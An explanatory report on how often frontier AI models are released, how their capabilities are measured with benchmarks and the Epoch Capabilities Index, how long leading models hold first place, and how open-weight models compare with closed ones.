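# How often frontier AI models are released, how long they lead, how fast they get cheaper and how widely open weights spread

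## Models, benchmarks, costs and open weights: the basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available when its developer releases it. The best known are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which read and write text and increasingly operate software for their users. Researchers track how often new frontier models appear, how long the best one stays the best, what they cost to train and run, and how many of them anyone can download. These findings matter to governments because an AI law has to specify which models it covers and when in a model's life they should be checked.

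### Making a model, running it and paying for it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. To set those numbers, or train the model, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through it and adjusts the weights a little after each batch to improve its predictions. The developer then trains it further on worked examples, rated answers and problems with checkable solutions. The scale of training is usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases on AI, estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, released in March 2023. It estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, but marks that figure "speculative".

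Inference means running the finished model to produce answers. Developers pay most of the cost of training before release, while inference costs money each time someone uses the model. Use is measured and priced in tokens, short pieces of text that in English average roughly three-quarters of a word. Developers sell access through an interface to their own servers (an API) and charge per million tokens, with a higher rate for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads.

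If a model costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, summarizing a 3,000-token document in 500 tokens costs about 1.1 cents. But many recent models are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and developers usually bill those steps as output. If the model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning first, the same summary costs about 21 cents at the same price per token.

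The reasoning can be worth paying for. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% with reasoning switched off and 78% with up to 32,000 reasoning tokens on practice problems for an American high-school mathematics competition. Both runs used the same weights.

Models are hard to count. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with two smaller and cheaper versions, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, and added the more expensive GPT-5 Pro in October. Most of these also come in several reasoning settings. Developers also update models without changing their names. Google, for example, released versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, May and June 2025. Someone counting releases could reasonably treat all of these as one generation or as a dozen products.

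### Benchmarks and how they wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, so that different people can test different models on the same questions and compare the results. GPQA Diamond is a typical and often quoted example. It is a subset of GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the subject wrote the questions. Other experts in the same field answered about 65% of them correctly. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, with free use of the web and more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing at random among the four options would give 25%. GPQA Diamond keeps the 198 questions that the expert reviewers answered correctly and most of the outsiders did not.

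By late 2025 the best models were scoring above 90% on the test, which makes it hard to tell them apart. Each question is worth half a percentage point, so a model at 93% has answered only four more questions correctly than a model at 91%, and some of the remaining misses may be errors in the answer key. Researchers call this saturation, and Epoch AI estimates that a typical benchmark stays useful for one to three years.

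Its data on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, show the effect. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and the original GPT-4 all scored 91% or 92%, so they look equal on that test. They differed on harder problems, though all three did poorly, and GPT-4 solved only 1% of the high-school competition problems. GPT-5 at its high setting solved 91% of those, so within two and a half years of GPT-4's release, that test too had little room left to measure improvement. GPT-5 scored 27% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private.

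Some benchmark creators keep their questions private to avoid contamination. Developers train on text from the open web, so once a benchmark's questions and answers circulate there, a model may have been trained on them, and a high score can then reflect memory. Developers can also train towards the style of a well-known test without using its actual questions. This is harder to detect, and private questions do not fully prevent it.

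### One scale from many tests: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Since every test wears out, a measurement that covers several years has to join old tests to new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the core formula, the score it expects from model *m* on benchmark *b*:

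$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, the number that the index reports. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale, and α is its slope, or steepness. When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how fast the score climbs around that point. Two of the benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 and very different slopes:

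| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The formula implies that scores saturate, because one extra point of capability raises the score by roughly α × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the current score. On ARC-AGI, that is about 5 percentage points when a model scores 50% and 0.4 when it scores 98%. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* noted that educational testers draw this as an "item information curve", which shows how precisely a question measures ability at each level.

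Epoch AI estimates the difficulties, along with the capabilities and slopes, by finding the values that together best reproduce the available results. Most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks. An early version held 1,123 results for 147 models and 39 benchmarks, at most a fifth of the possible pairs. The method works because the tests overlap. Some models were tested on both GSM8K and the competition problems, and others on both the competition problems and FrontierMath, so a model tested only on GSM8K can be placed on the same scale as one tested only on FrontierMath. Epoch AI keeps long-saturated tests in the index for this reason, as it explained in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of its safety researchers worked on it. Epoch AI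 holds the rights to the index.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In its September 2026 data, the original GPT-4 scores about 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, about 162. Only differences between scores are meaningful, not ratios. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the scale to Celsius, where going from 1 to 2 degrees is the same warming as going from 2 to 3, but 2 degrees is not twice as hot as 1. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time.

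The best score has risen faster since reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the non-reasoning and reasoning models that set a record on release. The first line covers ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and rises 6 points a year. The second covers thirteen reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5, and rises 14 points a year. It also starts almost 5 points above the first, so the change looks like a one-off jump plus a steeper climb. If the old relation to METR's measure still held, 14 points a year would mean the time horizon doubled nearly three times a year. But thirteen models are few to fit a line to, and the line was slightly too high in the summer of 2026. It put the best score at 164.5 in mid-August, when no model had yet passed Fable 5, though the actual best score was still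 within the 90% prediction band.

Those growth rates predate the change of method described in Álvarez and Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, which Epoch AI published on 4 November 2026. Epoch previously estimated a single best value for each model and calculated margins of error by refitting on 500 resampled versions of the data. The Bayesian version estimates a distribution of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope together. The published score is the average of that distribution, and the 90% interval runs from its 5th to its 95th percentile. The basic formula and the two anchor models did not change.

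The new method helps with close comparisons. In the September data, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 and Fable 5 scored 162.5, each with a margin of about 3 points either way. Because the margins overlap, readers can't easily tell which model is ahead. With the new method, they can count how often one model scores higher than the other across the plausible sets of values.

The index has a weakness with scores near 100%. Under its formula, a perfect score would need infinite capability, so Epoch AI caps every score at 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026), a LessWrong user, objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on that choice. They could, because on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9% taken alone implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% implies 22. The 11-point gap is more than nine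 months of progress at the recent rate. In practice the effect is smaller, though still present, because a model's other scores pull the estimate back and the index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

A model's score can also change slightly when other models get new results, because the index estimates all the scores together. OpenAI's o3 at its high setting scored 144 in an early version of the index, and o3 scored 147 in September 2026, so an ECI score should be given with its date.

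A single number may not be enough to describe a model's abilities. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* (2026), which builds on Barry's model, splits the scale into four abilities and adds human reference groups. It estimates that the best models matched a "skilled generalist" on agentic tasks by about summer 2026 but were still behind human experts on fluid intelligence. These estimates are uncertain, because four of the paper's ten runs settled on a second solution that moves the human groups and shifts the dates by months to years. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index.

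Two other rankings often come up in arguments about who is ahead. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a chosen set of tests itself and combines the scores into a weighted average called the Intelligence Index. This index is simpler than the ECI, but the firm has to start a new series whenever it replaces tests that are no longer useful. On LMArena, visitors write their own prompts and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The site ranks models by these votes, so the ranking measures what people prefer, including tone and layout.

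### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service or through hosts the developer approves. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Other companies can then sell access to it. Epoch AI's tests, for example, include models from the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek running on the servers of the American firm Fireworks. One company can release both kinds. In 2025 Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-235B but offered the larger Qwen3-Max only through its API. OpenAI, whose main models are closed, released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5. Based on Epoch AI's figures, the strongest open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026.

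People often use "open source" to mean open weights, but the term is stricter. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. Most well-known open-weight models don't meet it because their developers don't disclose enough about the training data. Someone who downloads one of these models can run it, study it and retrain it for a new purpose, but can't build an equivalent from what the developer published.

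Some open-weight models come under standard software licences, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, that allow nearly any use, including commercial use. Others have licences with more conditions. Meta's Llama licences, for instance, require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. Epoch AI's database labels the two kinds "unrestricted" and "restricted use", and the number of open models depends on whether the second kind is counted.

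## How often frontier models are released

Release cadence is the typical time between model releases, for one company or several combined. In 2026 a new model came out every day and a half, every week or every seven weeks, depending on which releases and companies one counts. Those two choices explain most of the difference between published figures.

### Published counts and their rules

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 releases of flagship text and reasoning models from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to July 2026. It covers seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It leaves out image and video models and counts a family of models launched on the same day as one release, so GPT-5 and its two smaller versions count once.

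*平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives a narrower count. It starts from a chart that covers only OpenAI and Anthropic and was viewed nearly a million times on X.

Wider counts include small models as well as flagships. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) covers every public language model that an online tracker lists for ten companies. An AI tool compiled it and nobody reviewed it, so it is a weak source, useful mainly for showing how a wide definition affects the count. Tunguz (2026), an investor, counted the models from major companies in Artificial Analysis's catalogue.

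Average days between releases:

| Who counted, and what | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 新智元: flagships, two companies | 73 | | | 18 (to September) |
| Segreto: flagships, seven companies | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 (to July) |
| Keenable: all language models, ten companies | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 (to July) |
| Tunguz: all models, major companies | | | | 1.5 (to August) |

The 2026 figures differ by a factor of twelve and show different trends. Segreto found that the gap between releases nearly halved between 2025 and early 2026, while Tunguz found a flat rate of about 20 models a month since November 2025.

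Both can be right. Segreto compares 2026 with the whole of 2025, including its slower first months. Tunguz starts in the month when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 within two weeks of each other, so his baseline is already fast. Keenable's wide count also levels off, with 84 releases in 2025 and 55 in the first seven months of 2026, a pace of about 94 a year. Releases of all kinds seem to have stopped growing quickly around the end of 2025, while flagship releases kept getting more frequent for at least another half-year.

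Segreto checked his dates against the companies' announcements, but his list omits Meta's Muse Spark. He writes that Meta had gone fifteen months without a frontier language model since Llama 4 in April 2025. Epoch AI lists Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, with a score of 155 on its capabilities index, level with Claude Opus 4.6 from two months earlier. Adding Muse Spark and its July update would shorten his 2026 average by less than a day, but the omission matters more for claims about Meta.

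### What pooling does to the number

Suppose five companies each release a model every 50 days, at evenly spaced times. Someone watching all five sees a new model every 10 days, although no company has sped up. If a sixth company joins at the same pace, the pooled gap drops to just over 8 days. Release rates add, so for companies with average gaps of *g₁* to *gₙ* days:

$$\text{pooled gap} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{g_1} + \frac{1}{g_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{g_n}}$$

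A company that must test each of its own flagships before launch has the time between its own releases to do so, while a regulator that must look at every company's flagships has the pooled gap, the time between releases across all companies.

By Segreto's figures, Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in early 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. These gaps imply that the two companies made a little over half of the releases he counts in each period, so their output grew about as fast as everyone else's. Segreto calls the industry-wide speed-up "largely a composition effect", because more companies began releasing models. That is a good explanation of why the average gap across all companies is so short, but a weaker one of why it shrank.

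Launches also bunch together, which can lower the median gap between them without changing the average. If the five companies in the example launched on consecutive days and then released nothing until the next round, the average gap would still be 10 days, but the median would be one day. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) covers Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6, Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3, which four companies released between 8 and 16 July. In the first week of September, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released new models within three days.

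Bunching makes little difference to Segreto's count, though. For the first half of 2026, his average gap between releases is 8 days and his median is 7.

### One company at a time

Looking at each company separately removes the pooling effect. Release dates up to spring 2026 come from Epoch AI's table. Later dates come from endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, which anyone can propose corrections to, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. OpenAI's *Changelog* confirms the dates of GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1. The table below covers OpenAI's numbered releases after GPT-5 (August 2025) and Anthropic's releases in its large Opus line after Claude Opus 4 (May 2025).

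| OpenAI release | Days since the last one | Anthropic release | Days since the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98 | Opus 4.1 | 75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28 | Opus 4.5 | 111 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 56 | Opus 4.6 | 73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | Opus 4.7 | 70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | Opus 4.8 | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 | 77 | Opus 5 | 57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56 | Opus 5.5 | 60 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 | | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 49 | | |

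The nine gaps between OpenAI's numbered releases since GPT-5 average 52 days, and the average is the same for the five gaps up to GPT-5.5 and the four after it. By this measure OpenAI has not sped up, though individual gaps range from 26 to 98 days. Segreto's figure of 35 days for OpenAI in early 2026 probably includes smaller launches, because the numbered releases alone are further apart than that.

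Version numbers are an imperfect guide here too. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026, but GPT-5.3 Instant, the version for everyday chat, came out only two days before GPT-5.4 Thinking, as 9to5Mac noted. Dating GPT-5.3 by the chat version changes the gaps before and after it from 56 and 28 days to 82 and 2, though the average stays the same.

The gap between Anthropic's Opus releases averaged 82 days up to Opus 4.7 and 53 days after it, although the last three gaps got longer each time. Opus is no longer the top of Anthropic's range, because the company added a more expensive line, Claude Fable. It released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

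Pooling Opus and Fable releases shortens the average gap since Opus 4.7 to 35 days. Adding the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models shortens it to 23 days, compared with 47 days between Opus 4 and Opus 4.7, counted the same way. Anthropic's average gap therefore shrank by a third within a single product line and by about half across the whole company. Pooling shortens the measured gap within a company as well as across companies.

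Release gaps measured over short periods can also mislead. In September, 新智元 calculated that the gap between Anthropic's releases had dropped from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days in the second. Anthropic's next release in either of its two top lines, Fable 5.2, came 48 days after Opus 5.5.

These dates help to test a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that circulated in June 2026. He had argued that if AI could improve itself even slightly, companies where this was happening should ship faster, and that he could see this only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counted each company's major releases over the previous four quarters and found 6 for Anthropic, 5 for OpenAI, 4 for Google, 2 for DeepSeek and none for Meta. Anthropic's rate had roughly tripled since 2023 and OpenAI's had more than doubled, so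 the analysis concluded that these two companies were accelerating and the other three were not.

SwiftAlerts's analysis has problems. It is supposed to exclude point releases, but OpenAI can't reach five major releases in those four quarters unless some of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 count. Its count of zero for Meta omits Muse Spark, which was released ten weeks before the analysis appeared. The companies it described as falling behind also did not stay behind. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), which counts each variant separately, lists 11 models from Google and 7 from Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, against 14 from OpenAI and 12 from Anthropic. Google released four of its 11 in the six weeks before that date. Of the two companies that SwiftAlerts called accelerating, only Anthropic was clearly still accelerating by then.

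### Why releases come faster

The simplest cause is that companies now release smaller updates. A new base model needs a large training run that takes months, but a developer can also train an existing model further and release it with a higher version number. Companies seldom disclose which releases share a base model, so outsiders can't tell exactly how many are updates of this kind.

Segreto thinks that much of the recent halving came from this switch, as companies stopped saving every improvement for one annual flagship. They can make that switch only once, so he distrusts his own extrapolations. These have the industry releasing one flagship a day around 2029 or 2030, Anthropic alone doing so in 2031 and OpenAI alone in 2033. Google reaches that rate in 2029 or not at all, depending on which years are used for the extrapolation. 新智元 reported that Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability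 AI, predicted the industry would reach one a day by early 2027. OpenAI's numbered releases have come at a steady interval of 52 days, so extrapolating from them gives no such date.

Companies can also raise the count by splitting a launch across several dates. OpenAI released all three sizes of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) on 9 July 2026, but it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September. Under Segreto's rule, the three GPT-5.6 models count as one release and the three GPT-6 models count as two.

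Competition pushes in the same direction. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly declared an internal "code red" over Google's Gemini 3 and moved staff from other projects, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.2 AI model after ‘code red’ to counter Google competition*. GPT-5.2 came only 28 days after GPT-5.1. The next numbered model came 56 days after GPT-5.2, so the code red may have brought one launch forward without speeding up later ones.

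In September 2026 Altman told CNBC that everyone was speeding up, partly because people were back from their summer holidays. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), which relayed the CNBC report, also quotes the head of the cloud company Runpod on "model fatigue" among customers who have to keep comparing models' prices and abilities. He blamed the pressure on companies to constantly attract attention.

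Customers still reward new launches. November data from the web-hosting company Vercel, which tracks the models developers use through its gateway, show use of a typical model peaking within four weeks of launch, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026). A company that waits three months between releases would spend much of that time selling a model that developers are already leaving. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace, even though its last two gaps between releases had been 77 and 56 days.

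The most consequential explanation for the faster releases is that AI now does part of the work of building AI. According to SwiftAlerts, Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write the training and testing code for the next Claude, and OpenAI's engineers do the same with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. 新智元 attributes the faster releases to the growing share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads, which Anthropic estimates was under 1% in February 2026, 12% in May and 26% in August.

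If that were already driving the release dates, the gaps should have shortened steadily through the year. OpenAI's gaps did not, and the gaps between Opus models grew from 42 days to 57 and 60 while Claude's share of the work was rising fastest. This is weak evidence against the idea, since research done in August may reach customers only months later, and Anthropic was launching a second top line of models at the same time. A company could also use the extra capacity to make each model better instead of releasing more models. SwiftAlerts itself notes that more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same pattern.

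### Whether faster releases mean faster progress

A company could double its release count by halving the improvement in each release. Segreto's test for real acceleration is therefore whether the gaps between releases shrink while the gain per release holds steady.

In a rough comparison using Epoch AI's index, OpenAI released models more often than Anthropic but didn't appear to improve faster. OpenAI's five releases after GPT-5, ending with GPT-5.5, changed its score by −0.3, +4.0, +2.2, +0.2 and +2.1 points, about 8 points in 259 days. Anthropic's four releases after Opus 4, ending with Opus 4.7, added 1.4, 5.2, 5.4 and 0.9 points, nearly 13 points in 329 days. That is about 12 points a year for OpenAI and 14 for Anthropic. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the smallest changes could be noise, and Opus 4 started further behind.

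Tunguz found a similar pattern across the whole industry. Models that raised the best score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index by at least 3 points came about 3.5 months apart. At 20 releases a month, that is about one in every 70 models. The 3.5-month figure is approximate because his data cover only about ten months, enough for two or three such gaps.

Switching to more frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. If a company's best internal model improves by a steady 12 points a year and the company releases it once a year, the public model is on average 6 points behind the internal one. With monthly releases, the average gap is half a point. Switching from yearly to monthly releases therefore narrows the gap by 5.5 points, which looks like almost half a year of extra progress even though the internal model improved no faster.

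Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals with this problem directly. It examines four measures of capability and prepares the data for each in four ways:

- **Records on release** keeps only models that beat every earlier one on the day they came out.
- **Named releases** keeps the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
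- **Daily maximum** takes the best score available on each day, which stays flat until a new record and then jumps.
- **Daily interpolated** draws a straight line between one record and the next, so that progress builds up gradually between them.

The interpolated version removes the catch-up effect. In the example above, its line rises 12 points a year before and after the switch.

Epoch then fitted eight curves to each dataset, ranging from a constant rate of progress to growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. It fitted each curve only to the earlier models and scored it on how well it predicted the next six months. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, which were the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index built from mathematics tests. This conclusion held for all four ways of preparing the data, so more frequent releases do not explain the speed-up.

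The speed-up does not match the release counts, though. The best predictions on those three measures came from separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. That is a single change around the end of 2024, although Epoch AI had earlier dated the change to April 2024 in its own index and October 2024 in METR's measure. Segreto's gap between releases kept shrinking after the change, from 29 days to 14 to 8. If releasing more often meant improving faster, the reasoning line should have kept getting steeper. It may have steepened slightly, because several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well.

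The fourth measure, WeirdML, tests models on unusual machine-learning tasks, with only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics problems, which computers can check automatically and developers can train models on directly. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much, however many models the companies release.

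## How long a model stays at the top of the benchmarks

A model's lead is the time from when it reaches the top of a benchmark or index until another model passes it. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one scale, GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. No model since has led for 100 days. Companies tend to stay ahead for much longer than their individual models do.

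### How Epoch AI counts leaders

Epoch AI sorted the models in its index by release date, kept each one that scored higher than all earlier models, and counted the days until the next such model came out. The count runs from GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023 to June 2026. It excludes earlier models because they have too few test results to score reliably.

Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4, and puts the median lead at about seven weeks. Its published scores, read in date order, show only 16 new leaders, so the 17 may include GPT-4 itself. The 15 leads that had clearly ended have a median of 49 days, which matches Epoch AI's figure, and an average of 52. The longest leads after GPT-4's were those of OpenAI's o1 (98 days) and o1-mini (96), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (84) and OpenAI's GPT-5 (61).

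Leads haven't shortened steadily since GPT-4. The three leaders of spring 2024 each stayed on top for 34 to 40 days. The next three, from June 2024 to March 2025, each stayed for 84 to 98 days, and the nine after that for 22 to 61 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that either GPT-4 was an exception that rivals needed a year to match, or competition has become much fiercer, with faster but smaller jumps. Larger jumps do seem to bring longer leads. o1-mini beat the previous leader by 6.6 points, and o1 then beat o1-mini by 6.2. These were by far the largest jumps in the series, where the median was 1.6 points, and they produced the two longest leads after GPT-4's. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet led for 84 days after a jump of only 1.2 points, so a small improvement can last if no rival has a better model ready.

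A leader with the same margin also loses its lead sooner when every company is improving faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, just after GPT-4 lost first place.

The length of GPT-4's record lead is also uncertain because Epoch AI has no score for the version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI released in November 2023. The April 2024 version scored 127.6, nearly 2 points above GPT-4. If the November version was already better than GPT-4, then GPT-4's lead lasted 237 days, which would still be the longest of any model.

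### What happens if small differences don't count

Epoch AI counts any rise in the estimated score, however small, as a change of leader, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted. A rough check suggests the effect is fairly large. For recent leaders, the bottom of the 90% range is a little under 3 points below the score. If a model had to beat the last accepted leader by at least 3 points to take first place, the number of changes would fall from 16 to 8, the median lead would rise from 49 days to 84, and GPT-4's lead would grow to 464 days.

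The list of leaders also changes. Google led twice under the original rule but never leads under this one. Anthropic leads once, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only because GPT-4o missed the 3-point bar by 0.04 points. If GPT-4o had cleared the bar, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would not have.

This rule is crude and doesn't replace a proper significance test, because errors in two models' scores are partly shared. But it shows that the "about seven weeks" figure depends partly on the counting rule.

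### Models change more often than companies

When the same leaders are grouped by company, the lead changes much less often. The dates and scores in this table come from Epoch AI, and the numbers in brackets are the days each model led.

| Company in first place | From | Days | Its leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 Mar 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 (352) |
| Anthropic | 29 Feb 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus (40) |
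| OpenAI | 9 Apr 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo (34), GPT-4o (38) |
| Anthropic | 20 Jun 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (84) |
| OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 194 | o1-mini (96), o1 (98) |
| Google DeepMind | 25 Mar 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (22) |
| OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 216 | o3 (55), o3-pro (58), GPT-5 (61), GPT-5 Pro (42) |
| Google DeepMind | 18 Nov 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro (23) |
| OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 180, to 9 Jun 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro (56), GPT-5.3 Codex (28), GPT-5.4 Pro (49), GPT-5.5 Pro (47 so far) |

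Only three companies have held the lead. OpenAI made 12 of the 16 models that took the lead after GPT-4, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind made 2 each. In 8 of the 16 changes, an OpenAI model replaced another OpenAI model. From the day Claude 3 Opus took first place until 9 June 2026, OpenAI led about 80% of the time, Anthropic 15% and Google 5%.

Anthropic lost first place in September 2024 and did not return to it until June 2026, almost 21 months later. It came close in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored less than a point below o1. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than the leader at the time, GPT-5.2 Pro, but OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day, and it scored 0.3 points higher than Opus 4.6. That gap is too small to show which company was ahead.

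Which companies lead, and for how long, depends heavily on whether the ranking includes OpenAI's more expensive Pro models. Without them, GPT-5 would have led for 103 days instead of 61. Anthropic would have taken first place in April 2026, when Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.4 by 0.1 points, and held it for a week until GPT-5.5 came out. xAI would have tied for first place in July 2025, because its Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 have the same score to two decimal places.

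The other choice is which date to use. Epoch AI dates each model from its public release. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 but had announced it on 20 December 2024, three days after the date from which o1's lead is counted. If models were dated from their announcements, o3 would have taken the lead before Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, Google would have had one spell at the top instead of two, and OpenAI would have led continuously from September 2024 to November 2025. That is a bit generous to OpenAI, because the score is for the released version of o3, which may have differed from the one shown in December. Still, OpenAI had already shown o3 before Google's 22 days in first place began.

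### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and ProPakistani, a Pakistani technology news site, reported that it had taken first place on the ECI, 161 to 160 over GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic had last led with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But in Epoch AI's study of leaders, which covers the same month, GPT-5.5 Pro is the current leader, with 161.29 to Fable 5's 161.00. By September, Fable 5 was ahead again in Epoch AI's data, 162.5 to 161.7.

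The order flipped twice because old scores shift slightly as new results come in. Such shifts rarely change the rankings, according to Epoch AI, but they can when the gap is a point or less. The two models' 90% ranges in the study's data are almost identical, so it is fair to call them tied.

Whether Fable 5 took first place on 9 June makes little difference to the median lead. If it did, GPT-5.5 Pro led for 47 days, close to the existing median of 49. But the answer does determine which company was ahead in the summer of 2026.

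According to ProPakistani, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 soon after launch because of a US government directive, and said it was working to restore it. The top-ranked model was therefore unavailable to customers for part of June. This didn't affect its ranking, because the ECI ranks models by their test results.

The ranking moved again in September. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave these scores on 16 September:

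| Model | Released | General ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September 2026 | 164 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 9 July 2026 | 162 |

On the September scores, Fable 5 led for 84 days, as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had, and Fable 5.1 led for two days. GPT-6 Astra then led for at most 75 days, because by late November Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had replaced the same companies' earlier models in the top two places on the index.

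### Different leaders in different fields

A general score doesn't show which model is best in each field. Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, each using only benchmarks from that field. Both use the same scale as the general index, so a maths score of 170 means that a model does as well on the maths tests as expected of a model with a general score of 170.

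In September GPT-6 Astra ranked first overall and scored a record 170 in maths, but it trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering, the field where AI companies compete hardest for business customers. Field scores are noisier than the general score because Epoch AI will calculate a field score from as few as two benchmarks.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the best for software engineering to date. Tests by Artificial Analysis (2026) give this claim some support, as Astra came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. A company announcing a model can usually find a respected test on which the model leads.

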